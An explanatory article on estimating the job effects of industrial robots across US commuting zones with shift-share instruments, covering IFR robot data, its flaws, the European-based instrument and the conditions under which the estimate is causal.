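# Estimating the Employment Effects of Industrial Robots with Shift-Share Instruments

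## Industrial robots, local jobs and why a simple comparison misleads

Industrial robots are programmable machines, most of them mechanical arms, that weld, paint, assemble and move goods in factories. Economists usually estimate how many jobs these machines destroy or create by comparing local labour markets whose industries adopted robots at different speeds. To avoid blaming robots for losses that had other causes, they predict each industry's robot use from the same industry's use abroad. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) established this approach with a study of the United States from 1990 to 2007, and most later work repeats, amends or disputes it.

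### What counts as an industrial robot

Nearly all of this research uses statistics from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body. The IFR (2026) bases its definition of an industrial robot on that of the International Organization for Standardization: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Müller (2025) explains these terms in *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's statistical yearbook. An automatically controlled machine follows a task program without anyone steering it by joystick or push button. It is reprogrammable if its owner can change its motions without altering its mechanical parts, and multipurpose if the owner can adapt it to a different application by altering it physically. A manipulator is a set of segments that turn or slide against one another, and the axes are the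 directions in which it moves.

Handling is the largest group of uses in the IFR's classification. Handling robots feed parts into moulding presses and machine tools, stack pallets and pack boxes. Others do spot and arc welding, spray paint, apply glue, or cut, grind and polish. Assembly robots drive screws, set rivets and fit parts together.

The definition leaves out much labour-saving machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that it excludes textile looms, elevators, cranes and conveyor belts because they have a single purpose, cannot be reprogrammed for another task or need an operator. Müller also lists as exclusions equipment that only loads and unloads machine tools, dedicated machines for assembling circuit boards, automated warehouse storage and remotely operated arms. The wheeled robots that carry goods around a plant count as service robots. If a firm mounts an arm on one, the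 IFR counts the arm in its industrial statistics and the platform in its service statistics.

A factory can automate heavily with special-purpose machines or software without adding to the robot count, so the estimates in this literature cover only one kind of automation. The narrow definition does make the count roughly comparable across countries and years, which is true of few other statistics on technology.

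### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). Firms installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The United States installed almost 38,500, passing Japan to take second place. The latest published total for American factories is 393,700 robots in 2024, up 3% from 2023, according to the federation's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). China had about 2,027,200 in 2024.

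These stocks are estimates based on what suppliers report shipping or installing, rather than counts of robots in factories. Outside Japan, where the national robot association calculates its own figure, the IFR adds up the last twelve years of installations, assuming that every robot leaves service after exactly twelve years. Müller notes that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a service life closer to fifteen years, while some of today's low-cost robots may last less than five.

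The years that matter most for the research are earlier, when robots were much less common. American firms had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1993 and 2007 the United States added one robot per thousand workers and western Europe added 1.6. The American increase seems small, which is relevant to claims about what robots did to employment in those years.

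Robots were also spread very unevenly across industries. Carmakers had 38% of them, electronics firms 15%, plastics and chemicals 10% and metal products 7%, a combined 70%. The car industry still leads in the United States, with 40% of new installations in 2024, but worldwide Müller puts electronics makers slightly ahead that year, at 128,899 robots against 126,088 for carmakers. This unevenness helps researchers because some American towns got many robots and others hardly any. But it also means that a study of robots can easily turn into a study of the car industry.

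### Why theory does not settle the question

A robot that takes over welding leaves less work for welders on each car, but its effect on the total amount of work is harder to determine. Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, some of which robots can do and the rest of which only people can do. As robotics advances, robots can do more of these tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call workers' loss of the newly automated tasks the displacement effect. It always lowers labour's share of an industry's income, and it may lower the number of people the industry employs.

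The productivity effect works against this. Cheaper welding makes cars cheaper. Buyers then purchase more cars or spend the money they save on something else, so firms in the car industry and elsewhere need more people for the tasks that robots cannot do. A smaller effect is that the automating industry grows at the expense of others and hires people for its remaining human tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo find little sign that this shift between industries mattered much in the American data.

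Whether robots reduce or raise employment depends on how much money they save. Suppose a robot does a welder's work for 95% of what the welder costs. The welder loses that job, but the car is scarcely cheaper and hardly anyone gains a new job from the saving. A robot that does the same work for a quarter of the cost displaces the same welder but frees far more spending. In the model, robots just good enough to be worth buying therefore reduce employment and wages the most, while robots that save a lot raise both. Labor supply can also change, since households that grow richer from automation may choose to work less.

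In this model, employment and wages always rise when a firm buys more ordinary equipment or when robots get better at tasks they already do, because no worker loses a further task. This is the reason for studying robots separately from machinery in general. But the distinction is an assumption about how the technology works, and a critic who thinks that ordinary machines also displace people will not accept that it is so sharp.

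In theory, robots could either raise or lower employment, so the answer has to come from data. Forecasts of which occupations machines could take over, such as Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, do not measure the effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that such forecasts ignore how other sectors and occupations respond.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

A simple approach is to fit an ordinary regression line to data on how much robot use grew and how much employment changed in many places. The slope would measure the effect of robots on jobs if nothing else that affected employment also affected robot purchases. Many things affect both, and Acemoglu and Restrepo give two examples from the car industry.

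Union wage pressure is one reason a simple comparison misleads. If American car unions push wages up, carmakers have more reason to buy robots. They also have more reason to employ fewer people, whether or not they buy robots, because labour costs more and their cars sell less well against foreign ones. Robot numbers then rise and jobs fall in the same places, and the regression wrongly attributes to robots the job losses that higher wages caused.

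A local recession in Detroit can also distort the comparison. Car plants there lay off workers and, short of cash and orders, may put off buying machines. Robot purchases and jobs then fall together, which makes robots look harmless or even good for employment. Using figures for the whole American car industry instead of Detroit's own does not remove the problem, because the industry is so concentrated around the city that a slump there can move the national figures.

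Union pressure thus makes the effect of robots on jobs look worse than it is, while the recession may make it look better. Both biases can be present at once, and the raw comparison alone cannot show which is larger. A larger sample would only estimate the same wrong slope more precisely. Adding controls helps with measured shocks, but data sets seldom include the mood of a union negotiation or the order book of a Detroit supplier.

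### Instruments, places and shift-shares

Economists usually address this problem with an instrument, a variable that influences the cause under study and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here, the researcher needs a variable that led some American industries to buy more robots than others for reasons unrelated to American workers or American demand.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use European robot adoption to predict American adoption, industry by industry, and then relate only the predicted part to the change in jobs. Several European countries were ahead of the United States in robotics in these years. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this largely to faster ageing, which made middle-aged production workers scarce and forced firms to find a substitute. A Swedish carmaker's decision to buy welding robots is unlikely to be a response to a wage deal in Michigan, but it may well reflect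 better robots, which American carmakers can also buy. The predicted part should therefore exclude influences specific to the United States. It does not exclude shocks that hit the same industries on both continents, such as competition from Chinese imports, and much of the debate over the method is about these shocks.

Researchers must also choose which units to compare. Graetz and Michaels's 2018 study, which pioneered the use of the IFR data, compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages and reduced the employment of low-skill workers. But comparing industries misses effects outside the industry that adopts robots, such as a hairdresser losing customers after a plant lays people off, or a new job in a different industry. Comparing whole countries would capture these effects, but there are too few countries and they differ in too many ways. Acemoglu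 and Restrepo compare 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Laid-off workers tend to look for new jobs and spend their money inside the zone, at least for some years, so a good part of the adjustment shows up there.

A comparison of places shows only the differences between them. If robots make cars cheaper for everybody, people in every zone gain, and that gain does not show up in the comparison. The displaced welders live in particular towns, so their job losses do show up. A local estimate is therefore likely to capture more of the displacement effect than of the productivity effect, and turning it into a national figure requires further assumptions.

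The last difficulty is that the IFR counts robots by country and industry, not by town. Researchers therefore use a shift-share measure. They take each industry's share of local employment before robots spread, multiply it by the growth in that industry's robot use (the shift), and add up the results across industries. A zone full of car plants scores high because carmakers bought many robots, while one that depends on tourism scores close to zero. *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (Dizikes, 2020), an MIT news office account of the study, reports that Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, all in Michigan, were the most affected places in the country. The measure uses a zone's mix of industries, not its actual robot purchases, so two zones with the same mix get the same score even if the firms in one of them never bought a robot.

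With European robot growth in place of American, the same sum becomes the instrument.

### Where the design came from

These parts all came from earlier research. Economists often call shift-share measures Bartik instruments, after Timothy Bartik, who in a 1991 book on local economic development predicted a place's job growth from its mix of industries and each industry's national growth. The use of foreign data came from research on trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson faced a very similar problem in a 2013 study of how Chinese imports affected American commuting zones. Americans may buy more from China because American demand is booming, and a boom also creates jobs. So they predicted the growth of American imports from China in each industry from what other rich countries were buying there.

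Acemoglu and Restrepo credit the earlier research on Chinese imports and apply its method to robots. They concede that the method is "not a panacea for all sources of omitted variable bias", which is the distortion that unmeasured shocks cause in an ordinary regression.

Estimates still differ. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the robots added between 1990 and 2007, about one per thousand workers, lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points in the average American commuting zone, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Researchers who applied the approach to Germany found no net job loss, because gains elsewhere in the economy offset the losses in manufacturing. Studies of Japan, and of the United States in later years, have found that employment grew where robots spread.

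## Building the robot exposure measure and the foreign instrument

The shift-share measure combines local job shares with a figure for how far robots spread in each industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo compute that figure twice, using American data for the exposure measure and European data for the instrument.

### Robot penetration in an industry

The industry figure is the adjusted penetration of robots, or APR. It is the rise in an industry's robots per thousand workers, less the rise that the industry's own growth would have brought. For industry i in country j it needs three quantities:

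- M(i, j, t), the number of robots in the industry in year t, from the IFR
- L(i, j, 1990), the industry's employment in 1990
- g(i, j), the growth of the industry's output from 1993 to 2007, as a proportion, so that 0.5 means 50%

Employment and output come from EU KLEMS, a database of what European industries produce and the labour, capital and materials they use. Penetration in one country is then

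APR(i, j) = [M(i, j, 2007) − M(i, j, 1993)] / L(i, j, 1990) − g(i, j) × M(i, j, 1993) / L(i, j, 1990)

and APR(i, EURO5) is the simple average of this figure over Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. Because the average is simple, Finland counts for as much as France. Multiplying by 1,000 turns the result into robots per thousand workers.

A hypothetical car industry employed 100,000 people in 1990. Between 1993 and 2007, its robots increased from 500 to 3,250 and its output grew by 50%. Its robots per thousand 1990 workers rose from 5 to 32.5, an increase of 27.5. If robots had grown only in proportion to output, the increase would have been 2.5. Subtracting this from 27.5 gives an adjusted penetration of 25.

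The subtraction comes from the task model, in which robots cost people their jobs only by taking over tasks that people used to do. An industry that makes 50% more cars in exactly the same way needs 50% more robots and 50% more workers, and the extra robots displace nobody. A little algebra gives the formula. Let θ be the share of an industry's tasks that robots do, x the quantity of each task it needs, and γM and γL the output of one robot and one worker. Then the industry uses M = θx/γM robots and L = (1 − θ)x/γL workers. Robot numbers can rise because x rises or because θ rises, and separating the two gives

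dM/L − (M/L) × (dx/x) = [dθ / (1 − θ)] × (γL/γM)

The left side is adjusted penetration, with output growth used in place of dx/x. The right side is the newly automated tasks, as a share of the tasks workers still had, times the number of robots needed to replace one worker. If a robot does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume when they calculate national effects, then one new robot per hundred workers means that about 3% of the workers' tasks have been automated.

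In practice the adjustment hardly matters. Industries had so few robots in 1993 that the plain rise in robots per worker accounts for 96% of the variation in adjusted penetration across industries. Electronics is the exception, since it already had many robots in 1993 and grew fast afterwards. The small correction is mostly good for the design, because output growth depends on demand and the measure is meant to capture technology.

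The formula uses 1990 employment throughout. If the denominator were current employment, robots per worker would rise in an industry that lost workers to foreign competition, even if it bought no robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also use hours worked to convert European employment into US-equivalent workers, so that robots per thousand workers are comparable between Europe and the United States.

### From industries to commuting zones

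Write s(c, i, t) for industry i's share of all employment in commuting zone c in year t. The variable under study and the instrument are then

US exposure(c) = Σ s(c, i, 1990) × APR(i, US)

Instrument(c) = Σ s(c, i, 1970) × APR(i, EURO5)

where both sums run over all industries. APR(i, US) follows the same formula as before, with American robots, employment and output, and with 2004 in place of 1993 as its starting year, for a reason that lies in the data. The names can mislead. In *Robots and Jobs* the plain phrase "exposure to robots" refers to the European version, and the American version always carries the prefix "US".

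The multiplication by local employment shares also follows from the model. If robots take over a tenth of the work in an industry that employs a fifth of a zone's workers, the direct loss is a fiftieth of the zone's jobs. Using a single penetration figure for each industry requires that robots can do the same tasks in that industry everywhere, which the model assumes.

The zones and penetration figures in the table below are invented. Zone A is a car town. Zone B has the same plastics industry but almost no car plants.

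| Industry | Penetration (robots per thousand workers) | Share of jobs in A | Adds to A's exposure | Share of jobs in B | Adds to B's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 25 | 20% | 5.00 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Plastics | 8 | 10% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.80 |
| Services | 0 | 70% | 0.00 | 89% | 0.00 |
| Total | | 100% | 5.80 | 100% | 1.05 |

Zone A's exposure is 5.8 robots per thousand workers and Zone B's is 1.05. The whole gap of 4.75 comes from the car industry. Plastics firms also bought many robots, but both zones have the same share of plastics jobs, so the industry adds the same amount to each zone's exposure.

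Real zones vary similarly. In many parts of the country, the European measure rises by only 0.27 to 0.67 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. It rises by two to five in parts of states including Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia, and by five to ten in parts of the rust belt and Texas. Most comparisons are between less extreme places. Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, is about one robot per thousand workers above Omaha, at the 25th, while Detroit is about nine above West Palm Beach.

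These differences are only loosely related to how much manufacturing a place has. In the 2017 working paper that preceded their article, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that the manufacturing share of employment explained about 18% of the variation in exposure. The rest came from the kind of manufacturing, since a textile town and a car town can have the same number of factory workers but very different exposure.

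### Why these five countries

The instrument uses data from countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, since their use of robots shows what the technology could do before American firms had fully taken it up. The IFR has robot counts by industry going back to the 1990s for nine European countries: the EURO5, Germany, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. Together they make up 41% of the world market for industrial robots.

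Acemoglu and Restrepo judge which countries were ahead of the United States in robotics by how many robots each had in 1993, how many it added afterwards, and how much robotics equipment it exported. Exports of robotics equipment per worker were three to four times the American level in Italy, France and Denmark, and more than six times in Germany, Finland and Sweden. Norway and the United Kingdom trailed the United States on all three measures. Spain added robots quickly in its car plants but was level with or behind the United States in other industries, and it exported no more robotics equipment per worker.

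Germany passes all these tests, but the baseline excludes it. Acemoglu and Restrepo think German adoption may be a poor guide to adoption in American industries because German firms had so many more robots than firms elsewhere. The EURO5 average is a much closer match, since American robot use followed nearly the same path at a level about 20% lower. The paper also reports versions with Germany and with all nine countries as robustness checks.

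Choosing countries because their robot use tracks the American pattern makes the instrument a better predictor of American robot use, but it doesn't ensure that those countries escaped the shocks that hit American industries. Countries with similar robot use may also have faced similar shocks.

The published article changed the choice of countries. In the 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo ranked nine countries by robots per worker in each industry and year and used the 30th percentile, because total American robot use had followed that percentile. They did not adjust for output growth. The resulting exposure values are smaller, ranging from 1 to 4.87 in the most exposed group of zones, compared with five to ten in the published article. Coefficients on the instrument therefore can't be compared between the two versions, which is easy to overlook because the variable is called "exposure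 to robots" in both. The estimates that use the instrument to predict American robots are comparable, and they are similar. The estimated loss was 0.37 percentage points of the employment-to-population ratio in the working paper and 0.39 in the article.

### Why 1970 shares, and why they stay fixed

The 1970 shares predate modern robotics. By 1990 some car plants had been using robots for years, so the 1990 shares may already reflect some of the effect of robots on local employment.

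Temporary swings in employment could also bias the estimates. Suppose a car town had an unusually good 1989. The car industry's share of its employment would be high in 1990, car jobs would fall back to normal over the following years, and the estimated effect of robots would include that fall. A good year in the late 1980s cannot affect shares from 1970, which reflect the town's long-run specialisation.

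Acemoglu and Restrepo use 1990 shares for US exposure. These shares are closer to the model, in which the relevant mix of jobs is the one in place when the robots arrive. A temporary bump in the 1990 shares does less harm here than it would in the instrument, because the analysis uses only the part of US exposure that the 1970-based instrument predicts.

Old industry shares miss later changes in local industry. If a car plant opened in a Tennessee town in the 1980s, the town still counts as having hardly any car workers, so the instrument predicts few robots there. These errors weaken the prediction, but they bias the result only if towns that gained or lost industries between 1970 and 1990 were also heading for different employment trends for other reasons.

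When Acemoglu and Restrepo split the years into 1990 to 2000 and 2000 to 2007, they recompute industry penetration for each period but keep the local shares fixed. If they updated the shares in 2000, a zone that had lost car jobs to robots in the 1990s would look less exposed in the 2000s because of the effect under study. Errors in one period would also carry over into the next.

### Faults in the robot data and their repairs

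The formulas require the number of robots in each industry, country and year, which the IFR's data often don't provide. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), a study of the database, explains that the IFR collects data from robot makers and national associations mainly to inform its own members, and that research use has always been secondary. The data are far more detailed for cars and electronics, the industries that buy the most robots, than for other industries.

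The data can be divided into 19 industries that are consistent over time. Thirteen are in manufacturing, from food to shipbuilding and aerospace, and six are very broad groups outside it: agriculture, mining, utilities, construction, education and research, and services. These industries do not exactly match those in employment statistics. EU KLEMS groups furniture workers with miscellaneous manufacturing, so Acemoglu and Restrepo move 40% of the miscellaneous workers into wood and furniture, based on US proportions. Car parts are harder to match because the IFR assigns robots that make rubber or glass parts for cars to the car industry, while the standard international classification puts the same factories in rubber or glass. Unless a researcher moves those robots back, as Jurkat and colleagues recommend, the robots are counted in the car industry and the workers in another, which overstates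 robot penetration in the car industry.

About 30% of the robots in the data used by Acemoglu and Restrepo have no industry label. They assign these robots to industries in the same proportions as the labelled ones, which multiplies every industry's count by about 1.4 and doesn't change their ranking. This is correct if suppliers omit the industry equally often for all customers, which nobody can check. Jurkat and colleagues put the unlabelled share of robot stocks at 27.9% on average for western and northern Europe between 1993 and 2019, and at 45.2% for the average country worldwide, with a steep fall after 2005. The fall could matter as much as the level. If the unlabelled robots of the 1990s mostly belonged to food companies, for example, better labelling later on would look like a surge of robots into food.

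To protect individual companies, the IFR has since 2015 published a figure only if at least four companies contributed to it. It moves figures with fewer contributors into an "unspecified" category or a broader one, so the industry that received the robots shows zero. The rule applies to installations from 2014 on but does not apply to the published stocks, so researchers who build stocks from installations for later years may find gaps that the IFR's own stocks don't have.

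**American industries before 2004.** The IFR reports a total for the United States from 1993 but breaks it down by industry only from 2004. This is one practical reason for relying on European data, which cover the whole period. It also means APR(i, US) can only measure the change from 2004 to 2007. To compare it with European changes from 1993 to 2007, Acemoglu and Restrepo multiply it by 14/3, which scales three years of change to a 14-year equivalent.

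The US exposure measure treats the industry pattern of 2004 to 2007 as typical of 1993 to 2007. As a check, the paper estimates the missing industry figures from the change in the American total between 1993 and 2004, and the estimated effect on the employment-to-population ratio moves only from 0.39 to 0.40 percentage points. But the F-statistics, which measure how well the instrument predicts US exposure, are identical to two decimals in both versions, and every coefficient shifts by the same 3 to 4%, as happens when one measure is a constant multiple of the other. The check therefore supports the overall scale of the measure but does not test whether the industry pattern also held in the 1990s. It may not have, because in the EURO5 countries robot adoption sped up in the car industry after 2000 and slowed in shipbuilding and aerospace. If American firms followed the same course, the 2004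 to 2007 data give cars too much weight.

Through 2010, the robot figures for the United States also include Canada and Mexico. Acemoglu and Restrepo regard this as a minor problem, because the United States made up more than 90% of the North American market and because an instrument removes the bias from random errors in the variable it predicts. The second argument holds only if the errors are unrelated to European adoption. If Canadian and Mexican robots were mostly in car plants, the error is largest in the industry where European adoption was also largest. Measured US exposure would then be somewhat too high in car-making areas, and the estimated loss per robot somewhat too small. The distortion cannot be large, because Canada and Mexico made up less than a tenth of the market.

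Later data allow a partial test. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, apply the same formulas to 2004 to 2016 to study applications for federal disability benefits. They rebuilt US exposure using only the change in American robot stocks between 2010 and 2016. The rebuilt measure had a correlation of 0.997 with their main measure, so the two largely agree on which zones rank high. A correlation cannot detect an error of scale, though their main results also held with the rebuilt measure.

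Müller mentions another, less discussed break in the data. Before 2004 the North American numbers covered only members of the region's robotics association, and from 2004 they drew on robot suppliers worldwide. Since the IFR's stock is the sum of the last twelve years of installations, the change between 2004 and 2007 adds three years of broad coverage and drops three years of narrow coverage, from 1993 to 1995. If non-members sold many robots in the early 1990s, some of the measured growth from 2004 to 2007 comes from the wider coverage.

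**Japan and Denmark.** Acemoglu and Restrepo follow the IFR's advice and exclude Japan from the instrument, although it is a leader in robotics with long records. Until 2000, Japan's figures included dedicated machines built for a single use, which the IFR's definition of a robot leaves out, and these machines stayed in the stock for years after the rules changed. They keep Denmark, although its robot data have no industry breakdown before 1996. For 1993 to 1995, they scale down the 1996 industry counts in line with the national total. One of the five starting points in the instrument is therefore an estimate, but Denmark had so few robots that an error could change the result very little.

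The IFR counts every machine as one unit, so a small arm bought in 2007 counts the same as a large welding robot bought in 1993. Jurkat and colleagues point out that an index adjusted for quality improvements would have grown faster. The data also leave out robots that companies build for their own use. On quality, Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that average robot prices differ only moderately between industries, from about $44,000 to $88,000, and they get similar results when they weight each industry's robots by cost. This twofold price difference is not negligible, but it is small compared with the difference in robot penetration between the car industry and, for example, textiles.

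### The first stage

An instrument is useful only if it predicts the variable it stands in for. The first stage is the regression that tests this:

US exposure(c) = π × Instrument(c) + controls(c) + error(c)

For 1990 to 2007, with the full set of controls, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that π is 1.15, so a zone whose European-based exposure is one robot per thousand workers higher has a US exposure that is 1.15 higher. In the invented example, the gap of 4.75 between zones A and B would predict a gap of about 5.5 in US exposure. With controls only for the nine broad regions the Census Bureau calls divisions, π is 1.19.

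The F-statistic is 33.62. It compares the strength of the prediction with the noise around it, and values below about 10 traditionally suggest a weak instrument. The F-statistic is higher for periods that overlap more with the years in which American industry data exist, at 73 for 1990 to 2014, 124 for 2000 to 2007 and 299 for 2000 to 2014. The coefficient also varies, falling to 0.75 for 2000 to 2007. Altindag and colleagues, who use European penetration from 1994 to 2004 to predict the American change from 2004 to 2016, report an F-statistic of 2,256 across 557 zones.

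These figures are less impressive than they look, because both sides of the regression come from the same 19 industries and from job shares that differ only in being measured twenty years apart. Two zones full of car plants are nearly the same observation, so the 722 zones provide far fewer than 722 independent observations. It matters more whether the industries that bought robots in Europe also bought them in America, and with 19 industries a reader can roughly check this by eye. In both places cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products gained more than 7.5 robots per thousand workers, while paper and printing, textiles, and wood and furniture gained few. The match is not perfect. With the earlier version of the measure, Acemoglu and Restrepo named basic metals, metal machinery and miscellaneous manufacturing as exceptions.

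The size of π matters as well as its precision, because the two-stage estimate equals the instrument's effect on employment divided by π. If US exposure is overstated by 10% everywhere, the estimated effect of a robot is about 10% too small. Rescaling three years to fourteen and including the Canadian and Mexican robots both affect the estimate through π.

### Did exposed places actually get robots?

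US exposure is calculated from job shares, and no one has counts of robots by commuting zone for these years, so the first stage cannot show that robots arrived in the exposed zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore look at robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots for manufacturers. A robot arm needs tooling, software and safety equipment to work, and services from specialised local firms make up about two-thirds of the cost of a robot. Areas with many integrators should therefore have many robots.

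Leigh and Kraft searched the web for integrators and recorded their locations. Acemoglu and Restrepo relate the logarithm of one plus the number of integrators in each zone to the zone's European-based exposure, with the same controls as in their main regressions. (Adding one keeps zones without integrators in the sample.) More exposed zones have more integrators, even without the ten most exposed zones, seven of them in Michigan, and with other measures of integrator activity.

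This evidence is useful but indirect. The data give integrators' locations at a single date after the period ended, so they cannot show that integrators arrived as exposure rose. Integrators might also settle near car plants because car plants have always bought a lot of engineering services.

In 2018 the Census Bureau began collecting better data by asking American factories how many robots they used. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, analysed the answers from about 35,000 plants. Their results support using integrators as a sign of robot use. An urban area with at least one integrator was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a "Robot Hub", a place whose factories use robots more than expected from its mix of industries.

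The exposure measure assumes that an industry's robots are spread across the country in proportion to its workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that they are not. The top tenth of urban areas had over 77% of all robots, and half of the areas had almost none. Some of that concentration reflects where robot-using industries are located, but large gaps remain within industries. In transport equipment, which includes carmaking, 39% of plants in the top quarter of states used robots, compared with fewer than 1% in the bottom quarter. Part of that gap may exist because some states build aircraft or boats, which also count as transport equipment.

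Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that researchers take integrators into account when they distribute the national robot numbers. This would show more accurately where robots are, but it could make estimates of their effects less reliable. Robot Hubs also tend to have higher union membership. If strong unions push firms towards robots and also affect employment in other ways, a measure that tracks actual local adoption would bring back the confounding that the instrument was meant to remove. Industry shares from 1970 do not reflect local decisions to buy robots in the 1990s, so they are a safer basis for estimating the effects of robots, even though they predict only crudely where the robots went.

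## What must hold for the estimate to be causal

The first stage shows that European robot adoption predicts American adoption. The estimate measures the effect of robots on jobs only if this predicted adoption is also unrelated to everything else that changed employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that other labour market shocks and trends were neither stronger nor weaker in commuting zones whose industries saw greater advances in robotics. Because the method compares zones with one another, shocks that fall mainly on the exposed zones would bias the estimate, but a recession that cuts employment by 2% in every zone would not.

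The equation behind the estimate is

change in employment(c) = β × US exposure(c) + controls(c) + u(c)

where β is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers and u(c) is every unmeasured influence on employment in zone c. The assumption is that, after the controls, the instrument is unrelated to u.

The invented Zones A and B, with 20% and 1% of their jobs in car plants, show how large the error can be. If buyers turned away from American cars and the plants cut 5% of their workers for that reason alone, Zone A would lose 1% of its jobs and Zone B 0.05%, a gap of 0.95 percentage points. The zones' exposure to robots differs by 4.75 robots per thousand workers. A researcher unaware of the slump would therefore conclude that each robot per thousand workers reduces a zone's employment by 0.2%, even if robots had eliminated no jobs. That is about a fifth of the roughly 1% reduction that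 Acemoglu and Restrepo report.

Acemoglu and Restrepo see two main reasons the estimate might not be causal. The industries that bought robots may already have been in decline because of weak demand, foreign competition, other new technology or bad labour relations. Or the places where those industries are located may have had other problems.

### Where the error comes from

Because the instrument is a sum over industries, the error in the estimate is one too. After the controls, the estimate differs from the true β by

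Σ APR(i, EURO5) × Cov[s(c, i, 1970), u(c)]

divided by the covariance between the instrument and US exposure. Each term multiplies an industry's robot growth in Europe by a covariance that measures whether zones with much of that industry did better or worse than others for reasons unrelated to robots.

Barring coincidence, the sum can be zero in two cases. In the first, called exogenous shares, every covariance is zero, so no industry's share of a zone's employment is correlated with unobserved shocks to employment there. In the second, called exogenous shifts, some covariances may be large, but robots grew no faster in industries concentrated in zones with bad shocks than in those concentrated in zones with good shocks, and there are enough industries for the terms to offset one another.

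### Exogenous shares

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, explain the first argument with an economy of two industries. If a zone's jobs are all in cars or services, the share of services is one minus the share of cars, and the instrument becomes

APR(services) + [APR(cars) − APR(services)] × car share(c)

Only the car share differs between zones. Robot growth rescales it, so the shift-share instrument gives exactly the same estimate as the car share alone. The study therefore compares car towns with other towns before and after robots arrived, a design economists call difference-in-differences.

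Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues prove that, with many industries, the shift-share estimate equals the one that uses every industry's share as a separate instrument and combines them with weights that depend on the shifts. If the shares are valid, the choice of shifts affects only how precisely the researcher can estimate β. Formally, validity requires that, given the controls, the share of every industry with a nonzero shift is uncorrelated with u.

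For the estimate to be causal, employment in car towns would have to have changed as it did elsewhere if no robots had come, and likewise for towns that specialise in plastics or metal products. Every difference-in-differences study relies on this kind of assumption. Car plants need not have been located at random. Car towns may always have had higher wages or lower employment than other towns, because the outcome is the change in employment.

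Exogeneity is a demanding assumption for industry shares. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, distinguish shares that are "tailored" to the cause under study from "generic" ones. In studies of immigration, the share of a city's residents who came from Cuba mostly determines how many more Cubans will arrive, so it may have little effect on wages through other channels. The share of a zone's jobs in car plants, however, determines how strongly the zone is affected by anything that happens to the car industry, including robots, fuel prices, imports and strikes. They give *Robots and Jobs* as an example of generic shares and conclude that a case based on exogenous shares would not be plausible there.

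They add that on this reading Acemoglu and Restrepo use essentially the same instruments, lagged industry shares, as Autor, Dorn and Hanson did for Chinese imports. The two studies can't both rely on the shares alone, because if a zone's industry mix affects its employment through imports, it isn't a valid instrument for robots on its own, and vice versa. Each study would have to control for the other's shock, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do for Chinese imports, and for every other large industry shock. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2019) had already named unobserved automation as the kind of shock that would invalidate the shares in the Chinese import study.

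### Exogenous shifts and the industry-level regression

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel begin by supposing that the government gives each industry a random subsidy. A zone's average subsidy, weighted by its industry shares, is then random too, even if the zones differ in every other respect. Zones with many skilled industries may be set to grow faster, but on average they will receive the same subsidies as other zones.

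An algebraic identity supports this. Let y(c) and x(c) be the parts of the employment change and of US exposure that the controls do not explain, w(c) the weight of zone c, z(c) the instrument, s(c, i) industry i's share in zone c and g(i) its shift. The ordinary estimate is

estimate = Σ w(c) z(c) y(c) / Σ w(c) z(c) x(c), summing over zones.

Since z(c) is itself the sum of s(c, i) × g(i) over industries, one can add up over zones first and over industries second:

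estimate = Σ S(i) g(i) ȳ(i) / Σ S(i) g(i) x̄(i), summing over industries.

Here S(i) is industry i's average share across zones, and ȳ(i) and x̄(i) are averages of y and x across zones, weighted by each zone's share of industry i. The second formula is an instrumental variable regression across industries, with the shift as the instrument. It always gives the same coefficient as the regression across zones.

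For example, suppose the two invented zones are equally large, employment fell by 1.9 percentage points more in Zone A than in Zone B, and US exposure rose by 4.75 more in Zone A. The regression across zones gives −1.9 / 4.75, or −0.4 points per robot. The table shows the industry version, with both outcomes measured relative to the average zone.

| Industry | Weight S(i) | Robot growth g(i) | Average employment change ȳ(i) | Average US exposure x̄(i) |
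|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.105 | 25 | −0.86 | 2.15 |
| Plastics | 0.100 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Services | 0.795 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.28 |

Services drop out of the sums because their robot growth is zero, and plastics because both zones have the same share of plastics jobs. That leaves −0.86 / 2.15, which is again −0.4. The −0.86 is the employment change in the places where car workers are concentrated. It includes the jobs of hairdressers and shop assistants there, not only those of car workers, so the industry version still measures a local effect.

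Borusyak and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true β under two main conditions and some technical ones. First, the expected shift must be the same for every industry, regardless of unmeasured influences on employment in the places where the industry is concentrated. Second, there must be many shifts, uncorrelated with each other, and no industry can make up a large part of average employment. The shares can be endogenous.

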